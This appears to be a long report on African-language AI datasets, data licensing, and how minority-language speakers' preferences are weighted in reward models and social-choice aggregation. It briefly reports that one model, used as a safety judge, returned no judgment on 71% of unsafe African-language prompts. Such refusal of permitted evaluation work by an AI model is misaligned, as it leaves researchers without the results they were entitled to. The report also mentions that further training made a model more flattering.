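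Anyone may use the volunteers' dataset commercially, but Cohere Labs' model card, *Aya Expanse 32B*, allows only non-commercial use of the model.

### Tiny Aya

*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) brought back some of the languages that Aya Expanse had left out. Its family of models covers 70 languages, and at 3.35 billion parameters the models are small enough to run on modest hardware. Ten of the languages are African: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Malagasy, Shona, Swahili, Wolof, Xhosa, Yorùbá and Zulu. The models cover 18 of the 31 low-resource languages in the Aya Dataset. The 13 missing languages include Kurdish, Somali and Sindhi.

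For Tiny Aya, models did much of the work that volunteers had done for Aya. The developers started with internal and external datasets and used machine translation to fill gaps. For some conversational prompts, Command A or DeepSeek-V3 then removed signs of translation and substituted local references and examples. A model therefore chose what to ask about Madagascar, which a Malagasy speaker had done in Aya's original collection. Three models then each answered the prompt, and Command A combined the parts it rated best into one answer. Salamanca and colleagues do not name the Aya Dataset among these sources, so it is unclear how much of the volunteers' writing reached Tiny Aya.

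The developers applied the preference stage directly only to Tiny Aya Global, the version meant for all regions. They used it to teach the model its name and its list of languages and to keep its answers safe. They then merged this version with regional ones to make three specialised models. In describing the stage, they don't say who or what chose between the answers. They kept the stage small partly so that other people could adapt the model to their own needs. A group of Hausa speakers, for example, could add its own preferences if it were able to collect them.

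GPT-4.1 rated open-ended answers from 1 to 7 on accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency, and the developers converted the average to a 0–100 scale. They had stopped using win rates after an early version of Tiny Aya beat Gemma 3 4B over 90% of the time in Welsh simply because it answered in Welsh, however badly. On a set of general prompts in 66 languages, Tiny Aya Global averaged 86.9 and Gemma 77.6, and Tiny Aya's scores varied much less between languages (a standard deviation of 6 points against 25).

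Mathematics answers can be marked right or wrong without a judge, and native speakers had checked the translated questions. Tiny Aya solved 39.2% of the problems in African languages, compared with 17.6% for Gemma 3 4B and 6.3% for Qwen3-4B, although both did better than Tiny Aya overall across the 35 languages tested. This is strong evidence that a small model can become much more useful to speakers of African languages when its developers plan for those languages from the start. Like the earlier tests of answer quality, it does not show whether the model's advice matches those speakers' values.

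## What African-language projects collect and who controls it

Aya's volunteers wrote examples in their own languages, but Cohere's researchers trained the models and chose which languages each one would cover. Members of Masakhane, the network through which El Oirghi and colleagues found judges for Wikipedia translations, have from the start trained models in the African languages they speak and published the results under their own names. As African-language data grows, researchers on the continent disagree about who should be free to use it.

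### Speakers as researchers

The Masakhane network began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning gathering. By February 2020 it had 144 participants from 17 African countries, the United States and Germany. About 30% of the world's living languages are African, but Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020), in *Masakhane*, cite a count in which only five of 2,695 author affiliations at the field's main conferences were African.

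Newcomers could train a translation model without a degree or an expensive computer. They chose a language and ran a notebook of ready-made code on a free Google service. The training text came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications that paired English with 101 African languages. Participants then posted their code and scores online, and members helped one another at weekly meetings.

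*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) explains why Masakhane gave its members no fixed roles. A translation system depends on people who write texts, translate them, decide which ones go into a dataset, build the model and check its output. For many African languages, unlike English and French, some of these jobs go undone, or the person choosing the texts can't read them. In ordinary crowdsourcing, speakers only supply data. In Masakhane, someone who joined because she wanted school materials translated could learn to train a model, then tell translators what kind of text its training data lacked.

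Members also chose what to collect. A group of Nigerians began translating their own writing, including undergraduate theses and personal religious stories, into Yorùbá and Igbo. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to gather phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. Within a year, more than 400 people had joined, and 33 of them had contributed 46 translation benchmarks for the languages they cared about most. The paper's first author is ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", which stands for the whole community.

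In ten days, eleven members also corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages by hand, often with help from family or friends. The results cast doubt on the automatic scores. The model for Dendi, a West African language, had learned from religious publications. On JW300 text set aside for testing, it scored 22.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. It scored 0.27 on medical questions from a COVID-19 survey.

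Most languages had only one volunteer evaluator, so it was hard to tell whether few edits meant a good translation or a lenient evaluator. On the same survey, the Yorùbá volunteer made about 9 edits per 100 words and the Igbo volunteer about 85, although the two models were trained on similar amounts of text. Nekoto and colleagues attributed the Igbo figure to dialect, because the model mixed several dialects and the evaluator had to settle on one. Two Hausa speakers corrected the survey separately, and the sentence scores based on their corrections correlated at only 0.56.

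### From volunteers to grants

The network now has a grant-making arm, the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The Hub aims to reach one billion Africans with AI in more than 50 languages by 2030, according to Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, which sets out the Hub's views on governance. In January 2026 the Hub invited proposals for combined image, text and speech datasets in 40 languages and for tests of AI in everyday African settings, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

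A larger call, LINGUA Africa, followed in May. It is a joint programme of the Hub, the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. It offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and up to $400,000 in cloud-computing credits, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). The partners received more than 800 applications from 64 countries and announced 26 winners in August at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos (Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026)). Some winners get money and computing, while others get only computing, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants*.

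The projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 lead organisations, 21 of them in Africa. Ten of the project titles mention health or medicine, and others concern farming, schools, courts or local news. Four projects include Hausa, and one of these adapts speech technology to the dialects of Kano, Sokoto, Zaria and Katsina. The projects also cover much smaller languages, such as Tjwao and Doma, which share a project with Tonga. A Senegalese university is collecting text and speech in Wolof and Pulaar to make AI usable for people who never went to school, a group that PRISM and Aya could hardly reach.

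Two of the funders, Microsoft and Google, build language models, so they could gain from the data. The Hub says it wants to move beyond the usual relationship between funder and recipient and to keep most of the value in Africa. Whether it can do so depends partly on the licences the projects choose.

### What the data can do for alignment

The table sorts African-language data by how a developer could use it. WAXAL is a Google-funded speech collection, IrokoBench and AfroBench are benchmarks, and AfriGuard is a safety dataset.

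| Kind of data | Example | Use to a developer | What speakers judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and speech | WAXAL | Teaches a model to read, hear or speak a language | Nothing about a model's answers |
| Labelled text | Sentiment and name labels | Trains and tests narrower tools | What a text means |
| Capability tests | IrokoBench, AfroBench | Check whether a model can handle a language | Mostly wording, since the right answers are fixed |
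| Safety data | AfriGuard | Trains and tests refusals | Whether a request is harmful |
| Preference data | El Oirghi and colleagues' translation pairs | Could train a reward model for translation | Which of two translations is better |

WAXAL has more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 languages, according to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa’s 2,000 languages*. Recordings like these could let a farmer in Kaduna ask about the weather in spoken Hausa, but they don't show which answer she would prefer. Still, the reward models' failures in Bodo suggest that a model that has learned more Hausa should make better use of preferences from any source.

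Developers can use capability tests to check whether a model has reached that point. IrokoBench uses human translations of questions on logical inference, mathematics and general knowledge, while AfroBench collects a wider range of tasks. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a shorter version of AfroBench that covers seven tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages, and Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 79.5 and 52.6. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better.

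Some of the scores also reflect how well a model follows the answer format. Llama 4 scored 11.2 in English on the knowledge test, where random guessing would give about 25, probably because the scoring software failed to recognise many of its answers. A low score in Wolof could have the same cause.

The readiness report uses test coverage to help decide which languages safety research should prioritize. It puts African languages missing from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, in its lowest group, except for Nigerian Pidgin. This leaves 58 candidates out of more than 2,000 languages. The rule is practical because testing refusals makes little sense in a language that models can't write. But it also leaves languages with little text short of safety data.

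### How AfriGuard was made

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, many of them Masakhane members, built a dataset of nearly 20,000 prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and Zulu. Models wrote most of the text, and native speakers checked it at several stages:

1. The researchers drew up ten categories of harm. They started from an existing safety benchmark and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, then consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa and a paper on African AI policy.
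2. Grok 3, a model from xAI, wrote about 500 scenarios for each language, in English, set in countries where people speak it. Three native speakers rated each one for plausibility and cultural authenticity.
3. Grok 3 turned each scenario into two harmless requests and two harmful ones, also in English. Three native speakers labelled every request safe or unsafe. They and a language coordinator also voted on the category of harm.
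4. Grok 3 received each request with its label and wrote a helpful answer or a refusal.
5. Google's translation software put everything into the African language. Native speakers corrected the wording and checked that the meaning had survived.

The researchers chose Grok 3 after trying several models. Some had too little information about recent events in the countries concerned, and others refused to write about sensitive subjects. Having a model write the harmful requests also reduced people's exposure to them. The annotators signed consent forms, and the researchers paid them more than the average daily wage in their countries.

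The speakers could reject scenarios that misrepresented their country, but the pipeline had no stage for adding dangers that Grok 3 had overlooked. They approved nearly all the scenarios, except in Wolof, where about 15% of the ratings were poor. A score of 3 out of 5 counted as good. Where annotators disagreed, the researchers discussed the scenario with them and sometimes found news articles or Facebook posts about events they had thought too rare.

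Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the safe and unsafe labels, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.985 and a score of exactly 1 in Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and Zulu. Agreement was this high partly because, where it was lower, the researchers told the annotators so and asked them to review their labels, without pointing to particular items. The requests were also easy to tell apart. In one Swahili pair about aid for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, one request is for instructions on registering a charity there and the other is for a fraudulent fundraising email. Speakers of any language would probably agree on those labels, but they might well disagree about what a chatbot should tell a teenager who asks about contraception. A dataset of clear cases provides little guidance on questions like that.

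The data can change how a model behaves. Training on AfriGuard raised the F1 score of Tiny Aya Earth, one of Cohere's regional models, from 75.5 to 86.8 when it sorted African-language requests into safe and unsafe. (F1 goes up to 100 and falls both when a model misses harmful requests and when it flags harmless ones.) However, the training also used AfriGuard-XL, an English-only extension that covers 40 countries and had not been checked by annotators, so the gain can't all be attributed to the speakers' labels.

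AfriGuard also shows that counting refusals can mislead. Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how safely ten models responded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, but the judge, also from OpenAI, may have favoured it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 in the African languages and 76.0 in English, and its African-language writing scored only 8.4 for quality. Weak models often failed to help with harmful requests because their replies were garbled or incomplete. Counting unanswered requests would make these models look safe, although they would probably fail to help with harmless requests too.

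When used as a judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned no judgment on 71% of the unsafe African-language prompts it received, so the researchers used another model that would answer, and people checked a sample of its ratings. Other researchers test whether hostile users can get around models' safeguards in African languages.

### Choices between answers

None of these projects set out to record which of two assistant answers a speaker prefers, or what speakers think about religion or the family. El Oirghi and colleagues came closest by collecting preference data, but only on translations. AfriGuard's labels include speakers' judgments about what a model should do, but each speaker assessed individual requests and did not choose between answers.

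The titles of the 26 LINGUA Africa projects don't mention preference comparisons or opinion surveys either, but titles are weak evidence of what a project will collect. World Food Program USA says its project will use "humanitarian community feedback", which could include ratings of a model's answers. Smaller collections may also exist elsewhere. Masakhane can reach many of the people needed to collect such data, including speakers who read the language, understand the models and know other speakers. Afrobarometer already has opinion data from far more Hausa speakers than AfriGuard's three annotators.

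### What an open licence gives away

A licence determines what other people may do with a dataset. Under CC BY, a standard Creative Commons licence, anyone may copy, change and sell the material if they credit its source. A company in California could train a commercial model on a CC BY collection of Hausa without contacting the people who made the collection. Those people would have no right to a fee and no say in what the model does.

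This freedom is useful to small developers too. A start-up in Kano can use the same data without hiring a lawyer or waiting for permission, and other researchers can check the results. But Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) object in *The Esethu Framework* that such licences treat all users as equally able to benefit. A firm with thousands of chips can do much more with ten hours of speech than a university department with one chip. Creative Commons itself reports concerns that CC BY and CC0, under which the rights holder gives up nearly all rights, can help global companies profit from African-language data while the communities that made it benefit little.

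Google provided money and guidance for WAXAL over three years, while universities such as Makerere in Uganda and the University of Ghana led much of the collection. The university partners own the recordings, but the licences allow commercial use. TechCabal's account relies largely on Abdoulaye Diack, a program manager at Google Research, who says the data belongs to the partners and not to Google.

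Ownership lets a university decide whether to record more speech and on what terms to publish it. It gives much less control over recordings that are already public. If the licence is irrevocable, as Creative Commons licences are, the university can't later stop a company from using the recordings under its terms. The speakers have even less control, since the university owns the recordings. Diack acknowledges the worry that local developers could come to depend on Google's products, but he thinks the greater danger is that Africa will be "left behind". He points out that developers can build on the recordings without using Google's paid services.

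### Licences that keep some control

The Nwulite Obodo licence treats users differently depending on where they are. Several research groups drafted it, including CIPIT, an intellectual-property centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. According to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, people in developing countries may use, change and share a dataset without paying. They must pass on modified versions under the same licence, and only within Africa or to other developing countries. Owners can ask users elsewhere for royalties or some other benefit. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that different terms for different users are fairer than the same terms for everyone. CIPIT's *NOODL* reports that Maseno University in Kenya applied the licence to Dholuo datasets in 2025.

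The Esethu licence bases its fees on who owns a company. Researchers may use the data free of charge for non-commercial work. Companies must apply for a commercial agreement, and the fee is waived for those with headquarters in Africa or majority-African ownership. Everyone else pays, and the owners must spend the proceeds on new data in isiXhosa or other African languages. (The published documents don't fully agree. The licence extract uses terms that forbid commercial use, while a comparison table in the same paper names CC BY-SA, which allows it.)

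The first dataset under this licence has ten hours of isiXhosa, read aloud by eight paid speakers. Rajab and colleagues used it to train a speech-recognition model and reduced its share of wrong words from 35.6% to 31.0%. They also project that reinvested fees could expand the collection from 10 to 893 hours within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original production cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Over a year, this comes to

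$$3 \times (1\% + 1.2\% + 1.44\% + 1.73\%) \approx 16\%$$

of the original cost. At the same cost per hour, that would pay for about 1.6 more hours. The projection must therefore depend on much cheaper recording or on income that these assumptions leave out. The licence can still ensure that a fee goes towards new data, but it can't make companies want to pay one.

Māori licences give communities the most control over their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, named its licence after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Rajab and colleagues analyse a set of Kaitiakitanga licences published by Karaitiana Taiuru, whose terms may differ from Te Hiku's. Under Taiuru's licences, nobody may use the data without permission, even for research. Māori custodians can veto a use, negotiate payment and withdraw access if somebody breaks the terms. The terms also apply to anything made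 from the data.

| Arrangement | What the owners can refuse | What they can charge for | What they can change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY-SA | Nothing, if users follow the terms | Nothing | The terms of new releases |
| WAXAL | New recordings or releases | Commercial use is already allowed | The terms of new releases |
| Nwulite Obodo | Onward sharing to richer countries | Use outside developing countries | Little for existing users in developing countries |
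| Esethu | Commercial use | Commercial use by non-African companies | The terms of each new commercial agreement |
| Kaitiakitanga licences | Any use | Commercial use, by negotiation | Access, after a breach |

The owners listed in the table may not be the people who spoke or wrote the words. Esethu's contributors transfer their rights in the recordings irrevocably, so that the dataset stays intact if someone changes their mind. They keep moral rights, and South African privacy law lets them ask for corrections or limits on use. A speaker who objected to a licensed product could complain, but the dataset's owners would decide what to do.

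### What restrictions cost

Licences with different restrictions can make data impossible to combine. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) audits more than twenty families of text collections used in African language research. CC BY-SA requires anything made from the data to carry the same licence, which allows commercial use, while CC BY-NC forbids commercial use, so one published dataset cannot comply with both. Van Gassen concludes that a ban on derivative works rules out even splitting the text into tokens or adding labels. A developer working in English can replace a collection with an unsuitable licence, but there may be no alternative in Zarma or Mooré, two of the languages van Gassen studied.

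Most of Masakhane's early models relied on JW300, a collection of text mined from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. In 2023, lawyers at CIPIT found that the website prohibited text mining. Masakhane asked for permission, the owners refused, and it stopped using the collection (*Masakhane: Use of the JW300 Dataset for Natural Language Processing*). According to the case study, this halted translation projects and pushed members to gather their own text. Copyright let a religious publisher block the use of the texts, and Zulu speakers had no more say in the refusal than in the original use.

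The same case suggests that restrictions may limit African researchers more than foreign companies. American courts increasingly accept training AI models as fair use, and European law lets research organisations mine text even if a website's terms forbid it. Most African countries have no clear equivalent. A licence that forbids commercial training might therefore stop a careful laboratory in Nairobi, while a company abroad relies on an exception in its own law. Europe lets owners opt out of commercial mining, so an explicit refusal can still have legal force there.

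Fees may also keep a language out of widely used models. A company preparing a model for 70 languages might get most of its data free. If the only good Dholuo recordings require a contract and a royalty, the company may drop Dholuo or replace the recordings with machine translations, which give speakers even less influence. Popular assistants would then still understand Dholuo speakers badly. But if a company needs the language for a product, a fee might pay for work that nobody else would fund. Neither Esethu nor Nwulite Obodo has been in use long enough to show which happens more often.

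### Speakers who do not want their language collected

A licence applies only to data that somebody has already gathered, and some people may prefer that nobody gather it. They may distrust the companies involved, dislike the idea of a synthetic voice in their language, or regard certain knowledge as private. A Damara speaker could be happy to explain traditional clothing but not want a chatbot to recite prayers. A group can hold all these views at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a study that draws on Masakhane's work, describes communities whose interests in data are distinct and often conflict.

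Nekoto and others collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, and translated them into English. According to Rajab and colleagues, they did not release the dataset because they could find no African-centred licence that would benefit its creators. The decision protected the contributors but prevented everyone else, including developers who wanted to support the language, from training on the sentences.

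An individual has far less power to refuse. About eight million people speak isiXhosa as a first language, and the Esethu dataset needed only eight of them, so a refusal by any other speaker would not have prevented the recordings. Refusing a project also doesn't remove what other speakers have put online, which web crawlers can collect without permission. A community with recognised representatives might agree on a common rule, which is the assumption behind the Māori licences, but no single body could easily speak for every Hausa speaker in Nigeria and Niger.

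Some people may object only to certain uses of their data. The Hub says projects should use data only for purposes that contributors agreed to, and should explain those purposes in a language contributors understand. Under that rule, a woman could let a maternal-health service use her recordings but not an advertising company. An open licence such as CC BY would allow both, because it permits use for any purpose. A project that promises both open data and limits on its use would have to ask contributors to accept every future use, or publish under a narrower licence.

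## How much weight speakers get in an alignment target

A developer can collect a group's judgments and still end up with the same model. In practice, a group's weight is how much the alignment target or the trained model would change if the developer added, removed or altered that group's judgments. A few hundred Hausa comparisons can have a great deal of weight if they are the developer's only evidence about some kind of question, but even ten thousand have none if nobody trains on them.

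### Present but outvoted

Here is a made-up example. Raters compare two answers to someone who wants to turn down a relative's wedding invitation. Response A suggests a polite text message, and response B suggests visiting the family to explain. Among raters from a majority group, 60% prefer A. Among raters from a minority group, 90% prefer B, so only 10% prefer A. If the minority supplies a share $m$ of the comparisons, the pooled preference for A is

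$$p_A = (1-m) \times 0.6 + m \times 0.1 = 0.6 - 0.5m$$

When the minority supplies 1% of comparisons, the pooled preference for A is 59.5%, half a percentage point lower than it would be without them. At 20% of comparisons, the pooled preference is exactly 50%, and B wins only if the minority's share is higher than that.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two scores and a 59.5% preference to 0.38, so further training would still favour the text message. Someone checking which groups are in the dataset would find the minority, but the model would advise its members much as if they had not taken part.

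A small group can change the result when the majority is almost evenly split. If 51% of the majority preferred A, a minority with the same views as before would need to supply only about 2.4% of the comparisons to reverse the outcome.

### When each language has its own scores

The calculation assumes that the two groups judge the same text, or that the reward model treats their texts alike. This holds for a Hausa speaker who judges answers in English. But if she judges answers in Hausa, the reward model can learn to score Hausa text differently. In the extreme case, a developer trains a separate reward model for each language. English-speaking raters then don't affect the Hausa scores, and B wins in Hausa with 90%, however few Hausa comparisons the whole dataset contains.

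The difficulty is then a shortage of evidence. If Hausa makes up 1% of a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, the Hausa reward model has 500 to learn from, and they have to cover weddings, medicine, homework and everything else people ask about. On a lopsided question this may be enough. When 90% of speakers prefer B, the majority among five random raters will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if 60% prefer B, five raters will give the wrong majority about 32% of the time, and it takes about 65 raters to bring that down to 5%. At that rate, 500 comparisons would settle seven questions. (A reward model also learns from similar prompts, so it does not need 65 votes on each one, but the arithmetic gives an idea of the scale.)

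Most multilingual reward models fall between these extremes, because one network reads every language and applies what it learned in English to the others. A simple formula for such partial sharing is

$$\hat{p}_A = \frac{n\,p_H + k\,p_E}{n + k}$$

where $n$ is the number of Hausa comparisons on some kind of question, $p_H$ is the share of them that favour A, $p_E$ is the share among English comparisons, and $k$ is how many Hausa comparisons the English evidence is worth. Real reward models do not calculate this explicitly. Suppose $k$ is 100 and the two groups have the same preferences as in the wedding example. With 10 Hausa comparisons the estimate for A is 55%, so the English preference still decides the answer in Hausa. With 25 it is 50%, and with 400 it is 20%.

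Sharing preference data across languages is a sensible default, since a reward model trained on only ten Hausa comparisons would be very poor at judging whether an answer is clear or correct. But the model then relies on English preferences wherever Hausa data is missing, including on questions where Hausa speakers differ. A developer could limit this by sharing more on accuracy and less on family life, though someone would have to decide which questions belong in which category.

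Separate scores do not remove the need for a common decision either. A company usually has one policy for all languages on what its model will refuse to do, and Hausa speakers can still be outvoted on that policy.

### Four weighting rules

When a developer does combine groups, it can weight them by the number of comparisons collected, people, countries or languages. The table shows estimates of the weight Polish and Hausa speakers would get under each rule. The estimates assume eight billion people, 195 countries and 7,000 languages, and use the lower estimate of 94 million Hausa speakers. The first row is based on LMArena's votes.

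| What counts equally | Polish | Hausa | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 10% | Probably under 0.2% | People already active on the platform |
| Each person | 0.5% | 1.2% | Speakers of large languages, whether or not they are online |
| Each country | 0.5% | 0.2–0.7% | People in small countries |
| Each language | 0.014% | 0.014% | Speakers of very small languages |

Counting each person equally would help Hausa speakers most. Giving every language equal weight would leave Hausa with about a hundredth of its share by population, because most of the world's languages are far smaller. Equal weight per language looks better for Hausa only if the list of languages is short. Among the 126 languages in LMArena's release, each language would get 0.8%.

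Weighting by country favours each country's official or largest language, and it still requires a rule for dividing a country's weight among speakers of different languages, such as Hausa and Tiv speakers in Nigeria. The lower end of the Hausa range in the table gives Hausa speakers a third of Nigeria's weight, roughly their proportion in the World Values Survey's sample, and none of Niger's.

Any rule that gives a group more weight than its share of the data also makes the result noisier. For groups with weights $w_g$, preferences $p_g$ and $n_g$ comparisons, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

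$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}}$$

In the wedding example, the majority supplies 9,900 comparisons and the minority supplies 100. If every comparison counts equally, the pooled preference for A is 59.5%, with a margin of error of 1.0 point. If the minority is a fifth of the population and the developer weights by population, the preference for A is 50%, with a margin of 1.4 points. If each group speaks one language and the two languages count equally, it is 35%, with a margin of 3.0 points.

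The 3-point margin is small next to the 25-point change in the result, but the formula treats every comparison as independent. If five people made 20 comparisons each, and each person's judgments were slightly alike (a similarity of 0.1 in the design-effect formula used for surveys), the margin would be about 5 points. If one person made all 100, as one person supplied all the Zulu examples in Aya's volunteer dataset, the margin for Zulu speakers would be impossible to estimate. Weighting cannot supply the missing information, as with the 120 survey respondents.

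It is usually better to collect more comparisons from the small group before adjusting the weights. Once that group has 1,000 comparisons, weighting the two languages in this example equally gives a margin of about 1 point.

### What a count of votes leaves out

Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how to combine conflicting preferences, in a field called social choice theory. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers face the same questions about whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They describe pooling different people's comparisons in one reward model as an opaque or flawed way to combine the answers.

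Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule it amounts to. They consider a reward model trained in the standard way on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of responses, from people whose identity it does not see. Such a model ranks the responses by

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

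where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is how many there are, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. This is the Borda count, a rule from elections in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets points according to her position. A developer who has never heard of the rule still uses it.

It is a reasonable rule, but other reasonable rules can choose a different winner. An example from Conitzer and colleagues has 23 people ranking three options:

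| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, chooses A. Ranked pairs, which gives priority to the strongest head-to-head majorities, chooses B. All three methods count the 23 people equally, so equal weights alone do not determine the outcome for a group.

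The Borda result also depends on a losing option. Without A, B beats C by 13 votes to 10. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule must let one person dictate the ranking if it ranks three or more options for any possible set of opinions, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two options without regard to a third. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a fair rule has to let preferences about other options affect how it ranks two options, at least to some extent.

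Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to university, trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit when it mentions the grant and 20% gain 50 points, the average gain is 9.2 points, but users would vote four to one against mentioning it.

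Low-resource language speakers could be in the same position if, for example, a model names an English-language helpline by default. Most raters would find an extra number in another language a minor nuisance, but a woman who speaks only Hausa would need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Asking people to score answers, as PRISM did, gives some information about how strong their preferences are, but two people with equally strong preferences may give different scores, such as 80 and 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous to favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

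Their partial remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response, so that developers can see where raters probably disagree. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses themselves when trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% when trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% when trained on both without being told which was which. The method detected a conflict that nobody had labelled, so it might also detect disagreements between language groups. But if a group supplies 1% of the comparisons, its disagreement would barely widen the range.

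Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. One dishonest rater among thousands of English raters makes little difference, but a rule that multiplies the weight of a language with five raters also multiplies the influence of any dishonest rater among them.

Some rules in social choice theory also choose more than one winner. They select a small set of options that reflects the voters in proportion to their numbers, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a model could list these options in one response. In the wedding example, it could mention both the message and the visit. This works for advice, but a model cannot both refuse a request and carry it out. Other rules produce probabilities, so the model gives different answers at different times. This is close to distributional pluralism. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*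 (2026), a survey of this research, treats disagreement between people as something developers should handle explicitly, with principles they can defend.

### Nobody can vote for an answer that isn't there

All these rules assume a fixed set of responses. In preference data, a model usually writes those responses, and the Community Alignment study by Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence of how much this limits what people can choose.

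The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in samples representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared three responses to each. Two expressed opposite values and the third was balanced. Most of the sets varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to personal autonomy ("self-expression"). Professional translators translated everything into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among the three responses and a fourth from the model Llama 3.3.

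The choices varied widely in every country. Most people's average scores were near the middle, but a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models and had GPT-4o classify their responses. GPT-4o had classified the prepared responses correctly 80–91% of the time. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. The models' scores matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

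If anything, the 41% figure overstates how many people the models match. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model reached on each of the two dimensions and counted everyone at or above both minimums, so someone far more secular than any model would count as matched. However, participants chose from responses that the researchers had written to differ sharply, while the models answered freely, so the two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable.

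This sameness carries over into preference data, because developers usually produce the responses by asking a model the same question several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included a traditional one, and 30% included one that emphasised survival values. A rater who preferred traditional answers could choose one on only about 150 of every 1,000 prompts. On the rest, she would pick the secular answer she disliked least, and her choice would go into the dataset as a preference for it.

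Zhang and colleagues told one model to write four responses together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely in the set. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

They also tested whether the extra variety affects what a model learns. For each PRISM prompt, they had GPT-4o choose the response that better fitted a particular value, such as traditional values. In effect, every vote came from a group with a single aim. Even so, training on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, hardly moved the model towards that value, and its responses beat the untrained model's about as often as chance would predict. After training on the more varied responses, the model's responses won about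 70–90% of the time.

A group with 100% of the weight can therefore fail to change a model if the responses do not differ in the way the group cares about. More raters and better weights could be of no use to speakers of a low-resource language if the set of responses is poor. The experiment is less informative about how people would respond to the trained models, because GPT-4o both supplied the votes and judged the results.

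With the new method, the team collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. Annotators chose among four responses to preset prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves, and continued each conversation for two to four turns. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing, where they could say if they disliked all four responses.

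About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi rather than English, or roughly 38,000 per language if they divided evenly. All four languages have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text. Indian participants in the survey answered in Hindi or English, so a Santali speaker could take part only in one of those languages.

The sampling method also might not work as well in a language like Santali, because it relies on a model that has learned a range of values and can express them when asked. A model asked for four varied answers in Hausa might write four that differ along American political lines and leave out a distinction that matters in Kano. Speakers could write some of the answers themselves, and Conitzer and colleagues note that people can express a preference by supplying the response they want. This takes longer than clicking on an answer,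 but it would not limit speakers to what the model can produce.

In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that returning participants preferred a Llama model further trained on all participants' pooled PRISM scores to the same model with only Meta's standard training. But the extra training also made the model wordier, more flattering and more likely to encourage a relationship with the user, so participants may have preferred it partly for reasons unrelated to whose values it reflected.

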